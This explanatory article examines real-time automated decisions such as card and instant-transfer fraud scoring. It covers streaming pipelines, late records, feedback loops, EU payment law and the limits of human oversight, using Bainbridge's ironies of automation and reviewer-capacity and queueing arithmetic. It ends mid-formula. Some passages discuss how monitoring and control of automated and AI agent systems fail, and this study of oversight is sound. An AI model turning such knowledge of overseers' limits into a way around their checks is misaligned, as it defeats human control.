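# Real-time automated decisions on big data and the limits of human oversight

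## What real-time automated decisions are and what human oversight can mean

A real-time automated decision is one that software makes about newly arrived data and carries out within milliseconds or seconds, usually before any person has seen the case. Card payments are a familiar example. When a customer holds a card to a terminal, the terminal sends the details over the card network towards the bank that issued the card, and on the way a statistical model scores how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, reports that Visa's scoring starts as soon as the merchant initiates the transaction. According to Visa's product page *Risk Essentials*, the scoring covers more than 500 attributes of each payment in about a millisecond and can draw on up to two years of account history. The bank's rules then turn the score into an approval or a refusal while the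 customer waits, without anyone at the bank or Visa having looked at the payment.

The timings are the companies' own claims, and they vary. Mastercard (2024) gives less than 50 milliseconds for a rival product. The difference hardly matters for oversight, because a person needs longer than either to read the merchant's name. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 257.5 billion transactions on the company's networks in the year to September 2025, an average of roughly 8,000 per second.

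Engineers call a body of records big data when it strains ordinary methods of storage and analysis. They usually describe it by volume (how much there is), velocity (how fast it arrives and how soon it must be used) and variety (how many forms it takes). Velocity is the property that leaves people too little time to take part in decisions. Card payments have all three properties; Mastercard's model, for instance, combines account, purchase, merchant and device information. A national census has volume and some variety but hardly any velocity, so statisticians can take a year to analyse it.

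It also determines how the computing has to work. In batch processing, an organisation stores its records and processes them together later, as a bank does when it draws up monthly statements. Real-time processing handles each record as it arrives from an event stream, a continuous sequence of time-stamped records. The result has to arrive within a latency budget, the time allowed between the event and the decision on it. "Real-time" does not mean a particular speed, and the budget may be a fraction of a second at a shop till and several seconds at a hospital bedside.

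Batch processing leaves time for a person to check a result before anyone acts on it, but people don't always use that time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare claimants had declared and sent out debt notices where the two differed. No customer was waiting for an answer, yet many employees processed the notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data. So targets, as well as speed, can keep people from checking automated decisions.

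A decision-support system makes a recommendation and a person decides, whereas an automated decision takes effect without a person's decision. This distinction blurs in practice. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that if an officer accepts a rating mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, and that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume automation and supervise the system accordingly.

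An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone does not show whether the officers were exercising judgment, since officers who carefully checked a good tool might agree with it as often as officers who had stopped thinking.

### Thresholds, alerts and two kinds of error

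A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts or raises an alert. An alert flags a case for a person to review. A bank may well use two thresholds, a high one for refusing a payment and a lower one for letting it through but asking an analyst to review it.

Wherever the bank sets the threshold, the system will misclassify some payments. A false positive, or false alarm, is a legitimate payment that the system flags or refuses, and a false negative, or missed case, is a fraudulent payment that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags or refuses more legitimate payments, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or better data can reduce both errors at once. Which error is worse depends on the application. The EDPS contrasts a bank, where a false alarm inconveniences a customer, with breast cancer screening,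 where a missed case can be fatal.

The proportion of alerts that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind sought. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. A system that wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will raise about 100 false alarms in those 10,000 and catch at most 10 frauds. Reviewers will spend most of their time on honest customers even if the model was built carefully, because any imperfect detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare enough.

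### Where a person can stand

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight broadly as at least one person supervising a system, typically with the authority to influence what it does by intervening while it runs, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting its parameters. The EDPS focuses on the period before an output takes effect, when an operator can still intervene, and regards oversight then as potentially the most consequential. For a card payment, that period lasts milliseconds, so people have to supervise the system at some other point.

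Some overseers act before the decision is made. Visa's software lets bank staff create, test and publish rules and keep lists of accounts that get special treatment. Human judgement has its greatest reach at this stage because one published rule governs every payment that follows. Staff may also have days or weeks to consider a rule, if the bank allows it. The rule-setter needs to know how many honest customers a rule would have refused last year and how much fraud it would have stopped. This takes someone who can read such figures, knows the trade and has authority, including the authority to refuse a launch. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should stay out of production until its makers have dealt with the risk. The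 drawback of acting at this stage is that the rule-setter decides about types of case and never sees the unusual case that nobody foresaw.

A person in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. In the opinion piece *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Kennesaw State University, 2021), Bill Franks gives the example of an algorithm that flags a possible cancer on a scan and a doctor who confirms it before surgery. He argues that this works because even a busy doctor has a manageable number of scans a day and treatment can be decided over days or weeks. The approver needs the evidence behind the recommendation and enough expertise to disagree with it. The time needed depends on the question. The EDPS points out that checking that a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows an offence takes longer.

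Formal authority to override an automated decision can be hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

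A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and steps in when something looks wrong. Franks thinks oversight of fast, high-volume systems has to take this form, with continuous monitoring of overall performance and a kill switch within reach. The watcher mostly needs aggregate information, such as a refusal rate that has doubled in ten minutes, because the individual decisions go by too quickly to read. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she wrote that an operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at "some meta level" whether its decisions are acceptable.

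Whether a supervisor has enough time depends on how quickly they can react and how quickly damage accumulates. If a fault hit Visa's whole network, a supervisor who took a minute to notice and half a minute to act would let about 700,000 payments through. Competence means knowing what normal operation looks like, and the EDPS checklist suggests periodically testing operators without the machine's help. It also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, a formal power to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal. Protection from reprisal matters because a false stop is expensive and everyone will know who ordered it.

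The remaining place for human oversight is after the decision, in audit and appeal. Much of what banks call fraud review happens at this stage. In a case study of its own product, Visa describes refusals during authorisation and fraud alerts within seconds, so an analyst who opens an alert will often find that the payment has already gone through or failed. The analyst can still block the card or ring the customer. Auditors work from logs, often from a sample of them, and need a record of the data and the rule behind each decision. They have time to review decisions, but the EDPS notes that the harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with errors that nobody notices.

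The person affected has to start an appeal, so appeals reveal only the errors that people notice. A customer whose card is declined at the till knows at once, but a job seeker who was never shown an advertisement does not know there is a decision to appeal. Whoever hears the appeal needs the authority to reverse the outcome and a way to get the rule changed, or the next customer will be refused too.

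### When oversight is effective

Information, time, competence and authority are the practical side of a more exact account. Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions, which they hold to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

- causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not allow;
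- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk;
- self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone concerned.

Authority belongs under causal power and information under epistemic access. Time affects both. An operator with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not know what is going on, and if the option to override lasts only a split second, the operator also has no causal power. The definition leaves out competence because competence works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what to do and to manage to do it.

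Self-control is the least obvious of the four conditions. A supervisor can lack it because of drunkenness, lack of sleep or boredom. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off, the oversight is ineffective on this account, and the fault lies in the job. The EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. Its list therefore leaves out attention, although the EDPS deals with fatigue and vigilance elsewhere. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) instead treats the supervisor's work as something to design, since people who find a task meaningful may be more likely to bring the right intentions to it.

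Sterz and colleagues observe that philosophers commonly require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility. On this account, a supervisor who lacked any one of the three was not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, whatever the job description said. The argument is conceptual and involves no measurement. The definitions leave the word "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and control. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. Still, the account can be used to test claims that a human is in charge. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) apply much the same test in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, when they say that human review can remain in name after the reviewers have lost the time, evidence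 or authority to do it.

### Speed, volume and stakes

Speed, volume and high stakes all make automated decisions hard to supervise, but people often conflate them. Speed determines whether anyone can intervene before a decision takes effect. Volume determines whether there are enough people to review the cases, even afterwards. The stakes determine how much it matters if nobody does. Franks uses examples to distinguish the three. A website that picks offers for its visitors makes enormous numbers of decisions quickly, but a wrong advertisement does almost no harm, so no one needs to approve it. A cancer diagnosis has high stakes but leaves time for a second look. Serious problems arise when a system combines speed, volume and high stakes, as a driverless car does.

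Stakes also vary within a single system. PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51% of cardholders who had experienced a false decline used another card, so for them the mistake was a nuisance. Someone with only one account, blocked on the day rent is due, has a much bigger problem. The bank may still be able to correct that mistake within the week, whereas a mistaken military strike cannot be corrected.

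Rationing human attention by stakes seems natural, but it assumes that a dangerous decision can wait. For AI systems that act through software tools, Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, requiring a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk ones, and requiring an independent channel of verification for high-risk ones. Under the EDPS checklist, oversight should likewise be proportionate to risk. Franks gives an example of a dangerous decision that cannot wait. He argues that a country under attack from a swarm of autonomous drones would lose if a person had to approve every defensive shot, so even a government that objected to autonomous weapons might feel forced to deploy them. His scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence about real air defence, but the difficulty is general. When a high-stakes decision has a very short latency budget, requiring human confirmation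 either makes the system too slow to be useful or turns the confirmation into a reflex.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far people can supervise such systems. Arithmetic on volumes and reading times can show that a promised review is impossible, but not that a feasible one works. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as time pressure, though usually on simpler tasks than the real job. Field measurements record how staff in hospitals or banks respond to alerts, but often leave it unclear which of their decisions were right. A case report shows that a failure can happen and how it unfolded, without showing how often such failures occur. Legal rulings determine what counts as human involvement in law, not whether the involvement helped anyone. Tests of safeguards come closest to what an operator wants to know, at least for settings like the one tested.

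## How a stream of data becomes a decision

Suppose a woman in Munich uses her bank's app to send €900 by instant transfer to a man she has never paid before. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the banks to get the money to him within ten seconds. At least three organisations handle the transfer: her bank, his bank and a settlement system that moves money between them. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (Porcelli, 2025) describes the order of the messages. Her bank reserves the €900 in her account and sends the order to the settlement system, which forwards it to his bank. His bank runs its own checks, accepts or rejects the payment, and sends its answer back by the same route. TIPS, a settlement system that the euro area's central banks run for these payments, has to process each one within five seconds.

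If TIPS uses all of its five seconds, the two banks share the remaining five. Her bank has to check for fraud before it sends the order on, because the man can spend the money a few seconds later.

### Inside the payer's bank

The bank's software first turns her order into an event, a record of who is paying whom, how much, from which device and when. It appends the event to a log, a file in which programs never change earlier records. Other programs can then read the records in order and reread them later. A large bank produces too many events for one machine, so engineers divide the log into partitions that different machines handle in parallel. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) presents a system of this kind that was built to detect money laundering in instant euro payments and assigns each payment to a partition by the payer's account. All payments from one account therefore stay in order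 on one machine, which can count them without data from the others. But payments from fifty victims to one fraudster end up in many partitions, and the software has to gather them before it can count them.

The machine cannot reread months of payments whenever a new one arrives. Streaming programs have limited memory and get one pass over the data, or a few at most, as Fragkoulis, Carbone and colleagues explain in *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020). The programs therefore keep running summaries, called state, and update them with each record. One summary might be the number of payments from the woman's account in the last ten minutes, and the period it covers is called a window. For a payment made at time t, Abolfadl defines a window of length W as containing every payment whose timestamp h satisfies t − W ≤ h < t, so a payment never counts towards its own total.

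A number such as this count is a feature, one of the inputs to the model. Other features come from stored tables, such as the age of the account or whether its owner has paid this recipient before. *FeatInsight* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud-detection system at a large bank with 784 features, including totals over seven days and details of the device's network address. The bank handles about 4.5 million transactions a day, an average of 52 a second, and its historical data hold 1.7 billion more. According to Tong and colleagues, the system responds in under 20 milliseconds (ms), compared with about 200 for a plain installation of Spark, a widely used data-processing engine. It keeps partial totals in memory and adds each new payment to them. This is a vendor's account of its own product, since two of the paper's authors work for 4Paradigm, the company behind the software.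 The paper doesn't name the bank or give figures for the improvement in fraud detection that it reports.

The model turns the features into a score, and the bank's rules compare the score with a threshold. More state can improve a model, at least by some measures. Abolfadl used simulated payments to compare a standard model with one that also followed the network of payments and kept a memory for every account. On a measure of how well a model ranks rare cases above the rest, where 1 is perfect, the standard model scored 0.005 and the other 0.172. Yet when each model could raise only 200 alerts a day, both caught 40 of the 44 confirmed criminal payments in the test data. An office with a fixed number of analysts would have gained almost nothing from the better ranking, although 44 cases are too few to be sure.

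The woman's bank then sends the transfer on, refuses it or holds it for a further check. For a while nobody knows whether the decision was right. If she rings next week to say that a caller tricked her into paying, the bank labels the transfer "fraud". Engineers join such labels to the stored features, train a new model to predict the labels, test it on later payments and put it into service.

The table shows one way to divide a latency budget of 200 ms, the limit Abolfadl set for 99% of payments. The individual times are illustrative.

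| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The bank appends the order to the log and copies it to a second machine | 20 ms |
| Partition | The record reaches the machine that handles the payer's account | 10 ms |
| State | The machine updates its counts and sums | 10 ms |
| Features | The software looks up the remaining features | 50 ms |
| Score | The model computes a score | 30 ms |
| Threshold | Rules compare the score with the thresholds | 10 ms |
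| Action | The bank sends, holds or refuses the transfer | 20 ms |
| Reserve | Slack for slow cases | 50 ms |
| Label | A customer or an investigator reports whether it was fraud | days to months |
| Retraining | Engineers fit, test and install a new model | hours to weeks |

Computing the score is usually fast. On a four-core processor, Abolfadl's software took a median of 2.7 ms from feature lookup to explanation, and 8 ms or less for 99% of 2,000 payments. But it ran as a single process, and a bank that spreads the work over many machines has to add the time that messages take between them. Slow cases matter more than the median. At 4.5 million payments a day, if 99% meet the time limit, 45,000 still miss it, and the bank needs a rule that either lets these through unchecked or refuses them.

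### Records that arrive late

A count of recent payments can include only those whose records have arrived. *One SQL to Rule Them All* (Begoli, Hyde and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system handles its record. After an outage, a system may process an hour's worth of payments in five minutes. Records also arrive out of order. Fragkoulis and colleagues name the network as the most common external cause, since some messages take longer to arrive than others. Merging several sources also shuffles the records, even if each source keeps its own in order.

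A program that adds up payments over a window therefore has to determine when the window is complete. It uses a watermark, the system's estimate that all events up to a given time have arrived. Begoli and colleagues define it formally as a function from processing time to event time that never decreases. If the watermark is x at processing time y, every record still to come should have an event timestamp later than x. The watermark can be a guess, commonly calculated by subtracting a fixed allowance, say ten seconds, from the latest timestamp so far. A longer allowance misses fewer late records but delays every result.

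Suppose the woman's bank refuses any transfer to a new recipient if the account has made three or more payments in the previous ten minutes. Her transfer arrives at 14:30:00. The state for her account holds two payments in the window, at 14:22 and 14:27, so the bank sends the money. But at 14:24 someone had also used her card on a train, at a terminal without a signal, which doesn't send its record until 14:31. By event time this payment belongs in the window, so the count should have been three and the bank should have refused the transfer.

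With an allowance of ten seconds, the watermark at 14:30:00 was about 14:29:50, and the record from the train showed that it was wrong. An allowance of seven minutes would have covered the delay, but the bank could not have treated the window as complete until 14:37. If the bank were compiling daily statistics, it could wait, or publish a figure and correct it later. For a payment, a corrected count helps only with the next decision. Fast systems therefore decide using the records they have, and some of their decisions rest on feature values that later turn out to be wrong even though the software has worked correctly.

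### From nightly batches to streams

For decades organisations computed such totals in nightly batches, which were complete but up to a day old. In 2011 the software engineer Nathan Marz proposed a combined design, later known as the lambda architecture. A batch layer periodically recomputed everything from the full record, a speed layer covered events since the last batch, and queries drew on both. Engineers had to write each calculation twice, once for each layer, and keep the two versions in agreement. In 2014 Jay Kreps, another engineer, argued for a single streaming program that could also reprocess old data by rereading the log from the start. Better handling of late records made this more practical. Early streaming systems mostly assumed that records arrived in order, or held them back to sort them. Later systems such as Google's Cloud Dataflow and Apache Flink process records as they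 arrive and use watermarks to judge whether the data is complete.

### Faults peculiar to such systems

Using a single program does not remove every mismatch between past and live data. Training-serving skew occurs when software computes a feature one way to train the model and another way to make live decisions. The model then receives inputs that differ from those it learned from, but the software keeps running, so engineers may not notice. Tong and colleagues found in their work with the fintech company Akulaku that checking whether the two versions agree can take months or even a year.

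Abolfadl wrote each feature once, had software translate it into separate versions for historical, streaming and live use, and tested them automatically. One test replaced all events from a given moment onwards with different ones and checked whether any earlier feature value changed. A change meant that the feature was using information from the future. The tests exposed three errors that human reviewers of the code had missed. An account's first payment was counted as having one earlier payment instead of none. The live version mixed up money going out of an account with money coming in. Some time windows included payments from the same millisecond as the payment being assessed. Each error would have made the model look better in testing than it was.

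The late card payment from the train would still pass such a test, because the test sorts events by when they happened. The payment happened before 14:30, but its record had not reached the live system by then. To exclude it from the training data, engineers also need to know when each record arrived.

A model's output can change when the model is converted for deployment. Abolfadl converted a trained model to ONNX, a portable file format, and the average score moved by less than one ten-millionth because the converted version added numbers with less precision. But on about 303,000 test payments, alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. Many scores were so close to the very low alert threshold, about 0.0004, that rounding errors pushed them over it. An engineer who had compared only the average scores would have approved the conversion, leaving analysts with more work and no explanation for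 it. Faulty feature data can also stop a system outright, as when an oversized feature file disrupted the network company Cloudflare in November 2025.

Drift is a change in the live data after the model's training. Customers may behave differently, or the same behaviour may come to mean something else, as when fraudsters learn to keep their payments below a suspicious amount. Changes in the law can also cause drift. When the European Union made instant transfers compulsory, at least a third of its payment providers did not offer them. A model trained before then would have seen few instant transfers from those providers' customers and might well score ordinary ones as odd. Drift can also change the number of alerts when the amount of fraud has not changed, because the scores shift relative to a fixed threshold. Retraining helps only once the labels have arrived, and by then the pattern may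 have changed again.

Feedback loops are harder to correct because the system's own decisions determine what data it can learn from. If the bank refuses the €900 transfer, no money moves, so nobody will report fraud. The refusal may have stopped a thief or blocked an honest customer, and the data will look the same either way. An engineer who treats refused payments as confirmed fraud trains the next model to repeat the refusals, while one who leaves them out trains it only on payments the old model approved.

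Missed crimes also distort the labels. In Abolfadl's simulation, a criminal payment is labelled as criminal only if an older set of rules flags it and an investigator agrees. Otherwise it enters the data as legitimate. Only 14.5% of the 2,995 criminal payments received a confirmed label, so about 2,560 crimes appeared in the training data as normal behaviour. Schemes designed to evade detection were labelled at roughly half the rate of standard ones. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how much real banks miss. A real bank cannot calculate its own figure because it does not know about the crimes it never detected.

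A bank could break the loop by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse, and by having investigators examine a random sample of the payments that raised no alert. But the first measure knowingly exposes customers to fraud, and the second occupies scarce investigators with payments that are nearly all legitimate.

### Why a reviewer needs the values from the moment of decision

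Suppose an analyst reviews the €900 transfer a week later. The database now shows three payments in the ten minutes before it, and the rule was to refuse a transfer at three, yet the bank sent the money. The analyst will reasonably conclude that the rule failed to run and may ask engineers to look for a fault that does not exist. The analyst can trace the discrepancy to the late record from the train only if the bank saved the count at 14:30:00, which was two. The confusion can also hurt a customer who appeals. If the bank refused a payment because of a duplicate record and then deleted the duplicate, the appeal handler will find neither a reason for the refusal nor the error that caused it.

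A point-in-time record preserves the information a system had when it made a decision. Abolfadl's system stores the model version, the code revision, a fingerprint that identifies the set of features, the time each stage took and the explanation the system gave. Each entry also contains a digest of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain, and a check finds the first broken link. The software writes these entries separately from the decision so that a slow disk cannot delay a payment. As a result, a crash before an entry is written could lose the record of a decision that has already taken effect.

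That list omits the feature values, which a reviewer needs most, because recomputing them from the log may give a different value from the one the model used, such as three instead of two. Storing them takes little space. At the bank that Tong and colleagues describe, 784 features for each of 4.5 million transactions come to about 3.5 billion numbers a day, or some 28 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

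Explanations need the same care. The method that Abolfadl used as a reference took 576 ms to work out which earlier payments had driven a score, nearly three times the whole latency budget. A faster model, trained to imitate it, took 2.4 ms, but nobody could tell how faithful the imitation was because the typical test case had only one earlier payment to identify. The system also drafted text for reports to the authorities. It used the same template whether or not particular payments lay behind the alert, which produced a sentence claiming that the alert rested on "0 related payment(s)". Investigators can catch such a sentence only if they have the stored values.

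### How the law shortened the window

Banks used to bundle transfers and submit them at set times, and an ordinary euro transfer may still take until the end of the next business day. Analysts could examine a suspicious payment before it left or recall the money afterwards. Abolfadl points out that instant transfers removed both opportunities. Under the European Union's regulation, the recipient's bank must make the money available and confirm that it has done so within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour and on any day of the year. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to accept instant transfers since 9 January 2025 and to offer them to their own customers since 9 October 2025.

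The time limit made one existing check unworkable. Banks must not move money for people whose assets the EU has frozen, and many complied by comparing the names of payer and payee with the sanctions lists at every transfer. The legislators explain in the preamble that this flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involved nobody on the lists. Staff could not verify the flagged instant transfers within the time limit, so banks rejected them. The European Union therefore requires banks that offer instant transfers to check their customers against the lists at least once a day and immediately after any change. It forbids them to repeat the check during an instant transfer. The ban covers only checks for EU asset freezes and similar measures against named persons, and leaves checks for money laundering and other sanctions in place.

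The preamble gives no numbers for the false alarms. Banks now have to report the share of payments they reject because of these sanctions, and the European Commission has until October 2028 to evaluate whether the change prevents needless obstruction. The reasoning is still sound for sanctions checks, because whether a customer is on a list does not depend on the payment. A bank can check beforehand and give staff hours to resolve a doubtful match. But suspicion of fraud often arises from the payment itself, and no daily check of customers could have picked out the €900 transfer.

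The EU is about to require banks to check each payment for fraud. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Payment Services Regulation, obliges the payer's bank to monitor each transaction before executing it. The recipient's bank must do the same before it makes the money available. People often call this real-time monitoring, although the article's wording is only "prior to the execution". A bank is liable for the payer's losses if it skips the monitoring, and it bears the burden of proving that it didn't, which gives it a financial reason to keep point-in-time records.

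Under the same text, a bank that has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud in an ordinary transfer must suspend the payment and give the customer the information needed to assess the suspicion. For instant transfers, the Council of the European Union drops the duty to contact the customer. The bank decides using its monitoring and any other information it has. If it refuses the payment, it must notify the payer within the ten seconds allowed and normally give specific reasons. It must not treat a payment as suspect merely because it is unusual. In practice, software will have to make the decision and supply the reasons, because no employee could do either in ten seconds.

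The Regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed it by 45 votes to two, and the plenary vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Parliament can still reject or amend the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members. If Parliament approves the text and it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the monitoring duty will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

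## The arithmetic of review capacity

Instant payments are too fast for a bank's analysts to stop, so the analysts review ordinary transfers that the software has held and alerts about payments that have already gone through. What they can achieve depends on the kind and amount of work that automation leaves to people.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge described the work that automation leaves to people. She argued that even designers who regarded operators as unreliable and tried to remove them still left them every task the designers could not think how to automate. Operators had to watch the automatic system and, if it went wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over themselves.

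Both jobs are hard for people. Bainbridge cited laboratory findings that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore needed alarms, but someone then had to notice when an alarm broke. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over was also hard, because skill at the controls fades without practice and an operator who steps in suddenly doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

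Even an alert operator could not check the computer's decisions in real time. Bainbridge wrote that to make this possible, the computer would have to use methods, and work at a rate, that people could follow, even if that made it less efficient. A payment system slowed to that rate would no longer be instant. For failures that unfold within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

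Bainbridge's case rests mostly on reasoning and on other people's studies, but it has held up. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and found that the technology was faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge also cited a study that bears on the amount of work. In 1980 Ephrath reported that a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made the decisions and now had to check the computer as well.

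### Cases, minutes and reviewers

An organisation has only so much time for checking. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one case takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available.

Take a bank, with invented figures throughout, that handles 10 million payments a day. Of these, 0.05%, or 5,000, are fraudulent. The bank's model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments:

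- true alerts: 5,000 × 0.80 = 4,000
- false alerts: 9,995,000 × 0.005 = 49,975

Of the 53,975 alerts, 4,000 are true positives, a precision of about 7.4%. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 4,500 hours a day, which would occupy 750 analysts who each spend six hours a day on cases.

Because fraud is so rare, the model's precision would rise only to 9.1% even if it caught every case. For half of its alerts to be right at the original catch rate, it could flag no more than about one honest payment in 2,500. As a rule of thumb, a detector's alerts are worth believing only if its false-alarm rate is about as low as the base rate.

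Computer security has the same difficulty because intrusions are rare among the events a detector examines. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low rate was.

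Suppose the bank has 200 analysts instead of 750. They supply 1,200 hours a day, about 27% of what the alerts require. They can give 14,400 alerts the full five minutes and ignore the rest, or give every alert 80 seconds. If they pick the 14,400 at random and recognise every fraud among them, they will find about 1,070 of the 4,000 flagged frauds.

The bank can also move the threshold. The rates in this table are invented too, but the pattern is typical.

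| Share of frauds caught | Share of honest payments flagged | Alerts a day | Precision | Reviewer hours a day | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 3,999 | 50% | 333 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 12,995 | 23% | 1,083 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 53,975 | 7.4% | 4,498 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2% | 204,400 | 2.2% | 17,033 | 500 |

At the 60% setting, 200 analysts can review every alert and find 3,000 frauds, nearly three times as many as they found by sampling from the longer list. A bank short of staff can therefore catch more fraud by flagging fewer transactions. It could get the same result by keeping the longer list and reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first, since those are the ones the stricter threshold selects.

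Each step down the table takes more review time per additional fraud found. Going from 40% to 60% takes 45 minutes per fraud, from 60% to 80% takes 3.4 hours, and from 80% to 90% takes 25 hours. If an analyst costs €40 an hour, each additional fraud found in the last step costs about €1,000, which is more than the woman in Munich was sending.

Analysts who have 80 seconds for a five-minute job will miss things. In a study of patent examiners that Naito cites, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that when a promotion cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

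Managers may not see the decline, because they count only the errors that reviewers catch. Naito shows this with two more quantities: p, the probability that a case contains an error, and d, the probability that the reviewer detects it. The organisation observes V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 cases, 10% of which contain errors, and detect 80% of the errors. They catch 80 and miss 20. If the volume doubles and the hurried reviewers detect only 40%, they still catch 80 but miss 120 instead of 20.

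L is an average, which is one reason to treat the constraint with caution. An experienced analyst may dismiss a familiar false alarm in twenty seconds and spend an hour on a strange one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists tend to treat such variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. A manager who enforced five minutes per case would satisfy the formula but make the reviews worse.

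### Why reviewers need slack

A bank can have enough reviewer hours in a day and still keep customers waiting, because cases do not arrive evenly. Let μ be the number of cases that one reviewer can clear in an hour, and λ the number that arrive. A new case finds N cases ahead of it on average, including the one on the reviewer's desk. Each of them takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new case, so its average time in the system is

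W = (N + 1)/μ.

In a steady queue, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time that each one stays, or N = λW. This relation is known as Little's law. Putting it into the first equation gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, that handling times vary a good deal (they follow an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes the cases in order.

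A reviewer who needs five minutes per case can clear 12 an hour. When 6 cases arrive per hour, each takes 10 minutes on average, half of it waiting. When 11 arrive per hour, the average rises sixfold to 60 minutes, 55 of them waiting, although arrivals have less than doubled. At that rate, one case in ten takes more than two and a quarter hours.

At 12 arrivals an hour the work exactly matches the reviewer's capacity, and the queue has no stable length. The reviewer runs out of cases in quiet spells and cannot use that lost time later to clear the backlog from busy ones. So V × L ≤ C is necessary but not sufficient. If cases arrive at random, C has to exceed V × L by some margin, and staff will appear idle some of the time.

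Larger teams need proportionally less slack. When 200 analysts share one queue, any free analyst can take the next case, so waits stay short until the team is much closer to its limit. But the queue still grows without end once arrivals reach the team's combined capacity. Bursts of arrivals, such as a wave of attacks on one bank's customers, lengthen waits at any staffing level.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, turns this into advice for companies that supervise AI agents. It recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A bank could slow ordinary transfers, but the ten-second limit rules this out for instant ones.

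### When help from AI lengthens the queue

Giving reviewers a tool that makes each case quicker can backfire, as Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Queue & AI*. In the model, an AI system drafts an answer using almost no human time, and a person checks it. Some errors get past the check, and those cases later take the same team a great deal of time.

The average wait before anyone starts on a case is

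wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m,

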